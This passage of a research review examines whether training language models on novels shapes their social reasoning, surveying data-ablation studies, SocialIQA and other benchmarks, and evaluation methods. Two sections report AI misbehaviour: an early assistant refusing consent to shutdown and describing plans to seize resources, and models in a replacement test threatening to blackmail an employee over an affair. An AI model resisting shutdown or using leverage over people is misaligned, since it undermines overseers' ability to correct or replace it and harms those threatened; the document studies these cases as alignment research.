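None of the GLUE tasks is about social reasoning. The closest is deciding whether a film review is favourable, and the model trained on novels and Wikipedia scored lowest on it, at 91.6% compared with 92% to 94% for the others. The study always used the novels and Wikipedia together, so it can't show what either contributed.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed text instead of adding it. They divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters without each kind in turn. They gave every model the same further training on question answering, then ran 27 tests on it. Three of these tests made up a common-sense score: SocialIQA, one about everyday objects, and one of general common sense. The table shows how each removal changed that score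 compared with a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Source removed | Share of the text | Change in common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| General web crawl | 27% | −8.0 |
| Books | 7% | −6.5 |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −5.9 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −5.8 |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 7% | −5.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −4.4 |
| Subtitles, chat logs and emails | 1% | −3.5 |
| Court filings and patents | 9% | −2.6 |
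| Other academic papers | 13% | −1.1 |

This looks like good evidence for including books. They made up a small part of the text, but only the web crawl, about four times as large, mattered more. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers collect more of both.

The rest of the table makes it hard to draw any conclusion about social common sense, though. Removing biomedical papers lowered the score almost as much as removing books, and it is hard to see what a model would learn about people's feelings from biomedical papers. The score may depend on some general ability that any well-edited prose improves, or much of the variation may be chance, since there was only one model for each row. On the one test in the set about the plots of books and films, the model trained without books scored slightly higher, by 1.0, than the model trained on everything. The books also included a lot of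 nonfiction, and the published score combines SocialIQA with two tests that are not specifically social.

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a remark is offensive, which is closer to a social judgment. Without books, the models got worse on all four sets of remarks. On a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers, for example, the score fell from 84.1 to 82.6, whereas removing Wikipedia lowered it only to 83.6. The model without books was also less likely to write offensive text. Books contained the most profanity and sexual content of all the sources they examined, so the scores may have fallen more because the training text lost insults than because it lost fictional characters.

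The best figures for the web come from Wettig and colleagues, who trained models of 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, choosing the web pages in different ways. They tuned some of the mixtures to do well on MMLU, a set of exam questions, or on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue. SocialIQA was one of their nine tests, though they weren't studying social knowledge. The table shows the SocialIQA scores alongside the shares of the two most relevant kinds of page. Guessing would score about 33% on SocialIQA.

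| How they chose the web pages | Creative writing | Family, friends and relationships | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for text resembling GPT-4 conversations | 5.4% | 4.4% | 50.7% |
| Mixture tuned for HellaSwag | 1.0% | 6.1% | 50.3% |
| At random | 1.9% | 4.8% | 49.9% |
| Mixture tuned for both tests | 0.3% | 5.1% | 49.3% |
| Mixture tuned for MMLU | 0.4% | 0.1% | 48.3% |
| Filter for educational value | 1.3% | 1.3% | 47.9% |

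There is only weak evidence here that pages about family and friends teach social common sense. The two models in the table that saw few such pages scored lowest, but another mixture, which adjusted only the topics of the pages, raised the share about family and friends to 6.1% and scored 47.6%, below everything in the table. All the scores lie within about three points of each other, and each comes from a single model. There is even less of a pattern for creative writing, since the mixture tuned for both tests had less than a sixth of the usual amount and lost only 0.6 points.

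The same mixture raised the average over all nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. Developers who choose their web pages by such averages could therefore remove most of the fiction and see their scores rise, without noticing that the social score had not changed. To find a mixture tuned for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to the results. The resulting mixture halved creative writing and raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%. HellaSwag takes many of its scenes from how-to articles, so the increase in tutorials may reflect the content of the test more than the value of tutorials.

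Other research trains very small models on about as many words as a child hears. Yam and Paek (2024), in *What Should Baby Models Read?*, trained models on 10 million words of speech to children, classic books, simple stories written by a language model, or a mixture. The choice of text clearly affected grammar. At one model size, the model trained on classic books scored 65.3% on a grammar test, and the one trained on simple stories scored 59.1%. But on a test of basic world knowledge, which covers helping and hindering as well as left and right, every model scored between 49.6% and 51.2%, where guessing gives 50%. With so little text, no kind of reading taught the models anything this test could detect, so the test can't show which kind teaches the most world knowledge.

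In *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a model trained on 100 million words of speech to children did better than one trained on 10 million on several tasks about causes and physical objects, but questions about what somebody believes remained hard. Both models learned from the same kind of text, so the comparison doesn't show what adding stories would do. *Cloze Encounters* compares books inside and outside Books3, a large pirated collection that is part of the Pile. It measures memory, because it tests whether models can fill in missing words from those particular books.

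### Why developers wanted novels anyway

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta tried to license books from publishers, found this harder than expected, and downloaded collections from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Someone at Meta wrote in an internal exchange that books were "actually more important than web data". OpenAI had earlier drawn 8% of GPT-3's training mixture from each of two undisclosed book collections, although they were far smaller than its web data.

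*The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) proposes an explanation: fiction contains certain patterns of human behaviour at a higher density than other text, and modern fiction also describes them in today's language. Elkins points out that if developers only wanted good prose, they could have avoided the lawsuits by using the many well-written, out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg. The pirated collections also contain everything from Nobel laureates to self-published erotica and novels based on games, so literary merit can't have been the main criterion.

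One of these patterns is the whole path from a feeling to an action to its effect on other people. A family history might record that Dana and her sister fell out over a birthday, while a novel would follow Dana from her guilt at the flower shop to her practised apology, her sister's cool reply at the door, and how that reply changed what Dana felt. Elkins also points to characters who misjudge each other and later find out, as happens throughout Jane Austen's novels. Biographies and scholarly books tend to present the conclusion and skip the mistakes that led to it. Novels also follow many characters who each know only part of what the others are thinking, and they show people saying one thing while thinking another, whereas a transcript would record only what was said.

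This account of what fiction contains is plausible, but it doesn't measure what models learn from fiction. Elkins calls it a "hunch" that the gains were large enough to justify the legal risk, and concedes that the court record doesn't establish whether fiction, as opposed to books in general, improved performance. Most of the books were nonfiction. Developers may have wanted more text, or longer documents, as OpenAI did when it trained the first GPT. They could also have been wrong about the books' value.

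Her argument is about density, so it would still hold if models could learn the same things less efficiently from other text. They probably can to some extent. The Olmo 3 base model did well on SocialIQA without a separate collection of novels, although its training text included some stories and question-and-answer material.

Meta tested the effect of adding books to Llama's training text, according to an internal document that became public in 2025. Adding science and technology books along with fiction raised Llama's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short factual passages, by 4.5%, while adding fiction alone raised it by 6%. Scores on SocialIQA rose by as much as 5.5% in these experiments. They are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how fiction affects social reasoning, and the results are consistent with what Elkins would expect.

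However, the figure for SocialIQA doesn't separate fiction from the other books, and the result for fiction alone comes from BoolQ, a test that has little to do with people and can be erratic. Wettig and colleagues dropped BoolQ from their comparison because a model trained on randomly chosen web pages scored 63.8%, while one trained on carefully filtered pages scored 54.4%, even though it did better on eight of the nine other tests. That difference is larger than the gain Meta recorded from adding fiction.

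## How fiction misrepresents people, and whether models inherit the errors

If models learn about people from novels, some of what they learn is wrong. Novelists have to keep readers interested, which an accurate account of most people's everyday lives wouldn't do. A model that learned from characters might overestimate how often real people quarrel, confess and take revenge. This may be one reason models exaggerate when they imitate partisans.

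### Clearer and louder than life

In *Biases Of Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson listed the main differences between fiction and real life, using a manual by a teacher who ran writing courses at the University of Oklahoma for more than twenty years. In one anecdote, a student called Wally is shocked to hear that his characters are dull, because he took them all from real life. His teacher replies that this is the problem. In fiction, a loyal person has to be almost unbelievably loyal, and an impatient one has to drum his fingers and interrupt people.

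Characters have simpler motives than real people, and they act on those motives and on what has just happened in front of them. The manual warns writers against letting a character act on a stray thought, as real people often do. Characters also show their feelings and intentions more clearly, and they mostly talk in pairs and get to the point. They tend to fight anyone who stands in their way, so open conflict is more common than in life. Their plans and choices decide how things turn out, whereas much of what happens to real people depends on chance and large social forces. Hanson adds that good characters tend to have other virtues as well, and that their good deeds are rewarded more often.

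In a novel, Dana's sister might respond to the late birthday flowers with an accusation she has been saving since childhood. In life she would probably say they were lovely, put them in water and complain to a friend a week later. Hanson thinks when people expect life to resemble fiction, they too often feel obliged to have the dramatic conversation. They feel bad when they back down, although he thinks backing down is usually wise. A model with the same expectation might wrongly advise Dana's sister to confront her.

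Hanson bases his list on craft advice and his own impressions, without counts of what characters and real people do. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) provides some counts for fiction, recording hundreds of features of about ten thousand published short stories. The main character's own choices settled the ending in 46% of the stories, and 59% presented those choices as morally mixed, so Hanson's description is too simple for much published fiction. But these stories come from anthologies, which are probably more literary than the romances and vampire novels in BookCorpus, and the study has no matching figures for real life.

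### A story is not a sample

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and errors in reasoning, argued in 2007 that it would not be enough for readers to correct for each distortion in fiction, for instance by assuming that real sisters quarrel half as often as fictional ones. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* points out that stories don't come with probabilities. Yudkowsky parodies a story that does, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A real author has to pick one, so the reader sees a single course of events in full detail and can't tell how many others were just as likely.

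The essay is about people who bring up films when they discuss the future of AI. Yudkowsky thinks they treat the films like historical cases, even though they don't believe them. Someone who has watched the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, may expect brain implants to make people cold, although the Borg are fictional. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. When somebody cited a character in a novel as evidence that brain implants add little to intelligence, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that the character had never existed.

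The same argument applies to a novel in which a wife forgives an affair. The novel may show well how a person could come to forgive, but it doesn't show what share of wives do. Reading a thousand novels about affairs would reveal only how often novelists choose forgiveness. Fiction is therefore a particularly poor guide to how often people do things, and a better one to why they might do them.

Readers may pick up false beliefs about how people behave even when they know they are reading fiction. In the comments on *Consume fiction wisely*, a forum post arguing that most fiction is harmful, one reader points out that no adult starts to believe in dragons after *Game of Thrones*. Another replies that it depends on the kind of belief, and suspects that fiction is particularly good at shaping beliefs about moral behaviour and how people normally treat each other. This seems plausible, because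 readers know that dragons are made up but can't easily tell when sisters in a novel quarrel more fiercely than real sisters usually do.

### From characters to people

To conclude that a model trained on fiction will expect real people to act like characters, one needs four premises:

1. Fictional people differ from real people in consistent ways.
2. A model trained on fiction learns how fictional people behave.
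3. The model draws on this when someone asks about real people.
4. Neither factual text nor post-training corrects the error.

The differences between characters and people are plausible but poorly measured. Models do learn something from fiction, since Roland and So found that training on novels improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. It is less certain that models apply fiction's patterns to real people, because they can also learn which patterns belong to which kind of text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word of a particular passage, not for predicting people in general. A model that expected as much violence in council minutes as in thrillers would predict the minutes less accurately.

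Suppose a deputy fisheries minister finds out that his adviser, Marta, has leaked his emails. A news item might begin, "The deputy fisheries minister confirmed on Tuesday that an adviser had passed internal emails to a newspaper. He". The next words are probably "declined to comment further". A thriller might begin, "So it had been Marta all along. The minister closed the laptop and", and "drove to her flat" is a good guess for what follows. A language model that predicts text well has to continue the two passages differently, even though they describe the same situation.

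When a model can't be sure what kind of text it is continuing, the best prediction is a weighted average:

P(confronts her) = P(factual) × P(confronts her | factual) + P(fiction) × P(confronts her | fiction)

Suppose that ministers confront the leaker in 5% of factual accounts and 60% of thrillers. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A plain question about what ministers usually do looks like factual text, so the model might give fiction a weight of only 2%. Its estimate would then be 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 6%, which is close to the factual 5%. But if the user sets the scene with a dark office and a ringing phone, the model might give fiction a weight of 50%, and the estimate would rise to 32.5%. Prompts that describe a dramatic scenario, such as those for simulated wars, may therefore make the model rely more on fiction than plain questions do.

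This reply has two limits. The 5% figure is the rate in factual accounts, which are also subject to reporting bias. A minister who quietly moves his adviser to another department doesn't make the news, for example. More seriously, there is little factual text about some kinds of behaviour. Few journalists hear what a minister says to his adviser in private, but novelists often write such scenes. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish fiction from fact would have little else to draw on. The problem should be smaller for family quarrels, because people describe those at length in blogs and forums.

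### Can models tell fiction from fact?

Models are very good at recognising famous fictional things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) paired well-known fictional things with real ones of the same type, such as a fictional river with a real one, and asked a model whether each was real or fictional. On average, the model gave "real" a probability of 99.4% for the real things and 0.2% for the fictional ones. Fictional patterns of behaviour, such as characters clenching their jaws, are harder to recognise because they have no famous names.

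Developers usually don't tell the model where a document comes from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, argues that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting each document's web address at its start made training more efficient. A test with scrambled addresses showed that the benefit came mostly from grouping documents by source, which suggests that models don't fully work out the grouping on their own.

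Even explicitly labelling a claim as false or fictional may not stop models from believing it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) further trained models on documents that made a claim and also flagged it as false, and the models came to believe the claim. The same happened when the label described the claim as fictional. This suggests that models don't neatly separate fiction from fact, but the way a document signals that it is fiction may matter. In an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a bare statement that a document was false, but believed the document clearly less when the prompt attributed it to a known author of fiction. This may be because models have seen plenty of fiction by known novelists but few documents that begin by saying they are false. If so, ordinary novels should mislead models less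 than the documents in *Negation Neglect* did.

### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, tested more directly what models pick up from novels. They collected 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019, most from bestseller lists, and sorted them by decade. They then further trained three existing models on one decade at a time, producing seven versions of each. Every version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" fifty times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers. The table shows some results for the largest model, Llama 3.

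| Who the model wrote about | After 1950s novels | After 2010s novels |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive who is a woman | 8% | 22% |
| A chief executive who is a man | 60% | 42% |
| A woman engaged to a woman | 2% | 12% |
| A Muslim who defaced a monument | 22% | 48% |
| A Black mathematician | 28% | 6% |

The three models also ended up with similar biases. Averaged over the decades, each made the nurse a woman in about 70% of its answers and the chief executive a man in about half. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases came mainly from the books rather than from the original models.

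Some of the numbers make this less certain. With fifty answers per sentence, the rise from 8% to 22% is only from four women to eleven. The 28% for mathematicians probably came from something other than the plots, because Black mathematicians were surely rare in the bestsellers of the 1950s.

The test sentences also read like the openings of stories. In one, the narrator has been searching for a murderer for three days and finally catches someone. A model that continues this in the style of a 1950s novel is doing what its latest training rewarded. The study did not include plain factual questions, such as what percentage of chief executives are women, and a model might have answered those correctly after training on novels from any of the decades. The study is good evidence that novels change whom a model writes about, but weak evidence that they change its answers to factual questions.

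### Tracing an answer about being shut down

Another approach is to start from something a model wrote and look for the training passages behind it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much a given passage of training text would raise the probability of a given answer:

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(passage)

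One ∇ term gives the direction of small parameter changes that would make the answer more probable, and the other does the same for the passage. If the two directions are similar, learning the passage also makes the answer more probable. The matrix in the middle adjusts for the model's predictions being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others.

One of the answers came from an early Anthropic assistant. A user asked whether it consented to being shut down, and it refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, followed by a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Most of the top passages were science fiction about AIs that behave like living things. For a much smaller model, the top passages merely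 shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about bishops in America after the Revolution.

This looks like the transfer that the argument predicts, since the larger model seems to have applied a human survival story to an AI. But the question was about an AI's own wishes, and there was little factual text on that subject to compete with fiction. And when the assistant described plans to seize resources in answer to two other questions, the top passages were almost all articles about the dangers of AI rather than fiction.

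The method is also only approximate. It estimates the effect of a slight change to a finished model, which may differ from what happened during training, and the researchers could search only part of the pretraining text. They ran the calculation on pretrained models, although an assistant with further training had written the answer. Hal's place at the top of the list therefore suggests that the scene influenced the answer, but it doesn't prove that the assistant would have agreed to be shut down if nobody had written the scene.

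### Stories about well-behaved AIs

That kind of proof requires changing the training text and checking whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this after some of its models failed a now well-known test. In the test, the model handles a company's email and learns that the company is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

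Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suggest that the model Claude takes the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. In the earlier formula, this means it gives fiction too much weight. They found some support for this in a related test about sabotaging research, where Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They think Claude most likely learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they didn't test that.

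They added fiction instead of removing it, training a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional, machine-written stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. They then gave this model, and one that had not been trained on the stories, the same ordinary training on conversations. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

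In a later experiment they added about 12,000 stories to a set of documents about the principles. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it kept its temper or set a boundary. Adding the stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. With the best combination of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

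This is the strongest evidence so far that fiction can affect what a model does outside fiction. But the comparison models weren't trained on an equal amount of other text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Kutasov and colleagues believe it was important that the stories showed AIs with good psychological health, but concede that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

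The results concern the model's own behavior, which may be a special case. A story about an AI gives the model a character to play, but the model isn't playing a character when a user asks how shoppers will react to a price rise. A model could stop blackmailing Kyle and still overestimate how many human employees would blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues could have checked this by asking both models how often people who are about to lose their jobs make threats.

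### Racing hearts and tidy endings

Models also write fiction, and their portrayals of people might reflect their assumptions about people. Russell and colleagues used another model to turn each of their 10,272 human-written stories into a short writing prompt, then gave the prompts to five assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story. In a check on twelve stories, its answers matched those of two human readers about 86% of the time. The table shows the results most relevant to feeling and motive.

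| Feature of the story | Human writers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Shows emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Mainly names the emotion | 29% | 8% |
| Main character's choice settles the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Ending depends on understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Main character's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |

A model tends to describe a tightening chest and cold sweat where a human author might write that a character felt afraid. Machine-written characters fit Hanson's list better than human-written ones in several ways. Their feelings are more visible, their morals are clearer, and they have more control over how things end. They fit it less well on conflict, since nearly half of the models' stories end in understanding or acceptance, and events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any others.

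Absorbing fiction's view of people does not fully explain why models exaggerate it. A model that had simply absorbed human fiction would show emotion through the body about 38% of the time, 43 points below the rate in the models' stories. All five models were assistants, so post-training may have rewarded vivid prose. The prompts may also have contributed to some of the differences. Each one had to convey the essence or theme of the original story, so the models knew the theme before they started, which could partly explain why their narrators keep stating it.

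A request for a short story specifies the kind of text a model should produce. An accountant who writes thrillers may fill them with racing hearts and clenched jaws without expecting either from her clients. Similarly, a model that mentions a tightening chest in most of its stories could still give a doctor an accurate estimate of how many frightened patients report one.

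## How social knowledge in a model is measured

Researchers use the word "probe" for any test meant to reveal what a model knows. Most probes of social knowledge are sets of multiple-choice questions. Some researchers instead check which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and a few compare a model's internal activity with recordings of people's brains as they read. Each method can overstate or understate how well a model understands people.

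### Mopping up after Alex

The best-known multiple-choice test of social knowledge is SocialIQA, which Meta used to measure the value of adding books. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (*Social IQA*, 2019) started from a database of 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. For example, paid workers expanded an entry about somebody spilling something into a small scene, and wrote a question with correct answers. In the finished question, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared and made a huge mess, and the model has to choose whether she will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

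Convincing wrong answers are harder to write than right ones, because people tend to give invented answers an odd tone that a model can learn to spot. The researchers therefore collected some of the wrong answers by asking workers a different question about the same scene. In a scene where Alex spills something, a worker asked what Alex needed to do beforehand might write "have slippery hands". This sounds natural because it was written as a right answer to that question, but it makes no sense as something Alex wants to do next.

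The test has 37,588 questions, and Sap and colleagues used about 33,000 of them to train the first GPT and BERT on the task. On the final test questions, the larger BERT scored 64.5%, GPT 63.0% and people 84.4%. BERT sometimes gave one character's feelings to another. For example, when Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, BERT chose a feeling for Alex that would have suited Aubrey.

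People disagreed with SocialIQA's answer key about one time in six, sometimes because the question was flawed. In one question, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the options for describing her are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". Both "giving" and "very generous" fit, but only one counts as correct. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a survey that found problems with question quality across more than 100 common-sense tests. A model that scores far above people on SocialIQA has probably learned the question writers' habits as well as something about people.

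### Answers without questions

A model can also pick the right option without using the scene if right answers tend to look different from wrong ones. Researchers check for this with an answer-only baseline, which gives the model only the options. Without the scene about Alex's spill, "mop up" should be no better an answer than "taste the food".

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) ran this check on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, without training it on any of the tests. The option with the highest average log-probability per token counted as Gopher's answer.

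| Test | Guessing | Options only | Options and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA (how to do practical tasks) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| WinoGrande (whom or what a word refers to) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| SocialIQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |

On PIQA, the answer options alone accounted for about three quarters of Gopher's advantage over random guessing. On SocialIQA they accounted for very little of it, so Hoffmann and colleagues consider that score a more reliable measure of common sense. The score was low, and they concluded that pretraining alone had not given models human-level common sense. They estimated from the trend that a model would need over 100 trillion parameters to match people on SocialIQA.

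SocialIQA's answer options do contain cues, though. Sap and colleagues had tried the same check on BERT, which scored 45.5% from the options alone and 66.0% with the scene and question, so more than a third of its advantage over guessing came from the options. BERT is far smaller than Gopher but did better from the options alone, probably because it had been trained on 33,000 SocialIQA examples and had learned what right answers tend to look like.

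One remedy is to score each option by how much the question raises its probability:

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

"Mop up" should score high on this measure, since the spill makes it much more probable. Feldman and colleagues used a similar subtraction to find facts about musicians.

### Where newer models stand

Models caught up with people on SocialIQA with far fewer than 100 trillion parameters. The larger Olmo 3 base model, from 2025, has about 32 billion and scored 83.9%, close to the human score of 84.4%. Some of the improvement comes from a change in how researchers present the test. Gopher judged each option without seeing the others, while people see all three together. "Giving" is a good description of Tracy, but comparing the options shows that "very generous" is a better one. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) found that showing models all the options at once raised SocialIQA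 scores by up to 24% and largely closed the gap between strong models and people. Researchers had earlier cited that gap as evidence that models might lack social intelligence.

Leading models now answer most simple multiple-choice questions about people correctly. *ZenGen* (2026) tested 20 models on SoMBench, a new test with several question formats. The models averaged 94.5% on questions with a single correct option. On the whole test, however, even the best model got roughly a quarter wrong, and the weakest scored 29 points below the best. The paper suggests that many models can pick out a plausible social answer when the evidence is all in one place and there are few options.

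A high score on SocialIQA might still be useful if it predicted how well a model handles other social tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* by ranking 23 open models, released between 2022 and 2024, on SocialIQA and on eight other tasks, which included interpreting sarcasm, indirect requests and what a speaker implies. The SocialIQA ranking had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the others, and a model typically moved about six places between rankings. PIQA, which covers practical physical tasks such as separating egg yolks, predicted the eight tasks better, with an average correlation of 0.38. Removing about a third of the SocialIQA questions to get rid of flawed ones made almost no difference.

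Some of the eight tasks were very small, one with just 31 questions, and small tests give noisy rankings. The common-sense tests predicted results on false-belief tests, but so did a set of mathematics and logic questions. SocialIQA may therefore mostly measure a model's general ability. If a model scores higher after training on novels, the gain could come from general improvement rather than better social knowledge.

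### The nanny and the boy

Base models often handle questions badly, but they always give probabilities to words. Researchers can use these to compare two sentences that differ in one respect, known as a minimal pair. For a model that reads from left to right, the score of a sentence with n words or pieces of words is:

log P(sentence) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

To score a sentence with a model that reads left to right, researchers add up the log-probability of each word given the words before it. Pretraining adjusts the model to raise this same sum over the training text. For models like BERT, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

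A published test includes the pair "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The table uses this pair as a worked example, with invented probabilities.

| | Nanny tutors boy | Boy tutors nanny |
|---|---|---|
| The | 10% | 10% |
| First person | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| tutored | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| the | 30% | 30% |
| Second person | 5% | 0.02% |
| Sum of the natural logarithms | −23.3 | −26.8 |

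The model assigns the first sentence about 31 times the probability of the second (e^3.44), so it gets a point. After only two words, however, the first was one-twentieth as probable as the second, because boys are mentioned in print more often than nannies. The comparison is reasonably fair because both sentences use the same words, with the two people swapped. Comparing either sentence with one about a lawyer and a plumber would mostly measure how common the words are.

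The pair comes from *Event knowledge in large language models*, which tested five pretrained models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT. In some pairs, the swapped version was impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher. The models scored the possible version higher in 93% to 98% of these pairs, and people rated it higher in all of them. In other pairs, such as the nanny and the boy, the swapped version was unlikely but possible. The models were right in 74% to 84% of these pairs, and people in 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events.

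Social common sense depends mainly on telling what is likely from what is merely possible. A guest who keeps glancing at the clock could be hoping to stay all night, and Dana could be delighted to have forgotten her sister's birthday, but both are unlikely. A model that rules out only the impossible will miss most of what adults know about each other.

The good results on impossible events also depended on which sentences were tested. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, noticed that the possible sentence in earlier tests was usually also typical. They tested base models on pairs in which the possible event was odd and the impossible one used a word that suited the topic. For example, a guest could discover the cure for a disease, but a medication could not. In the hardest pairs, like this one, every model rated the impossible sentence as more likely at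 least half the time. Larger models did no better, and in one family the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

The model again seems to be relying on association, as with "birthday" and "flowers". But a model's probabilities reflect which words are likely in text, and sentences about a cure probably mention medication more often than guests. A model could give "medication" a high probability and still explain, if asked, that medicines don't discover anything.

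### Manners are easier than furniture

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a comparison that reduces the problem of common words. Each of their 4,374 items has two contexts and two target sentences. In one, a person is being polite or rude to someone, and the targets state that the person is respecting or insulting them. The model's score for a target T after a context C is:

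log P(T | C) = Σₖ log P(tₖ | C, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The model gets half a point if "respecting" is more probable after "polite" than after "rude", and another half if "insulting" is more probable after "rude" than after "polite". Each word's probability is compared only with that same word's probability in the other context, so it doesn't matter whether "respecting" is rarer than "insulting". Guessing gives a score of 50%.

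The researchers tested 20 open models, from an older GPT-2 to Llama 3, and asked 1,262 people to rate the same material. The table shows some of the eleven areas, with the best model chosen separately for each.

| Area | Example | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | polite, so respecting | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Social properties | dependable, so trustworthy | 83.9% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
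| Social relations | pays the salary, so is the boss | 76.1% | 85.6% | 99.2% |
| People's wants and other traits | likes it less, so prefers the other | 68.3% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Physical interactions | dropped, so moving towards the ground | 67.2% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| Spatial relations | to the left, so the other is to the right | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

Manners and character were among the easiest areas, and the positions of objects were the hardest. This fits the idea that text is a good source for norms, since people write about rudeness far more than about which side of an object someone is on. The differences between areas remained when the researchers accounted for sentence length, word frequency and the design of the items.

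But the easy social items require little social reasoning. Knowing what "polite" and "respecting" mean is enough to answer the first example. The models do worse when they have to keep track of who pays whom, or which of two things someone prefers. They also did better on items that were easier for a crude method based on word associations, while people did not. These scores come from models released by early 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better.

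### Reading Harry Potter with a model

Researchers can also look for things that affect human readers but that a model doesn't seem to represent. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of the first Harry Potter book and four reading the next one. Each word appeared on a screen for half a second while sensors around the reader's head measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

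The researchers gave GPT-2 the same words, each with the 19 words before it, and took the resulting numbers from one of its inner layers. They fitted a linear formula that turned these numbers into predicted brain signals, and tested it on stretches of text they hadn't used for the fitting. Each word then had an error:

error(word) = average over sensors of (predicted signal − recorded signal)²

A large error means the readers' brains responded to something the formula didn't capture from GPT-2. To see what the worst-predicted words had in common, the researchers had GPT-3 compare the 100 worst-predicted sentences with the 100 best-predicted and suggest differences. A second model then checked the suggestions on other sentences. Emotional intensity, conflict between characters and body language ranked near the top. Another suggestion was characters interacting with their surroundings. The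 researchers grouped these under two headings, "social and emotional intelligence" and "physical common sense", though complex grammar also ranked near the top.

Training GPT-2 further on SocialIQA improved its predictions of readers' brain activity at most sensors between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. For part of that time, the improvement was larger for words that raters had marked as social. A general gain in language skill is unlikely to explain this, because the extra training didn't make GPT-2 noticeably better at predicting the rest of the book. SocialIQA may be a poor guide to which model is best, but a model does seem to learn something from its questions that readers use.

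This result can be consistent with EWoK, where social items were the easiest, because the two methods test different things. A model can represent that rudeness is insulting without representing how tense a quarrel has become. Conflict and body language were also typical of the passages where novels helped Roland and So's BERT most. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining text, so their study doesn't show whether a model trained on more fiction predicts the readers better.

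Brain recordings are hard to interpret because they pick up a reader's reaction to a scene, such as tension, along with the reader's understanding of it. A model could understand the scene without sharing the reaction. GPT-2 might also hold the missing information in a form that a linear formula can't use. The evidence is also limited. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the search with one person listening to six spoken stories, GPT-3 again suggested emotional and dramatic language, but only one of its top ten suggestions was statistically significant, and it concerned fiction or exaggeration.

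### Seen before, or worded differently

Sap and colleagues published SocialIQA in 2019, so its questions and answers have had years to spread across the web. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training text. Suppose a model can work out 70% of the answers but has also memorised the answers to a random 40% of the questions. It will score 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%, which is close to the human score.

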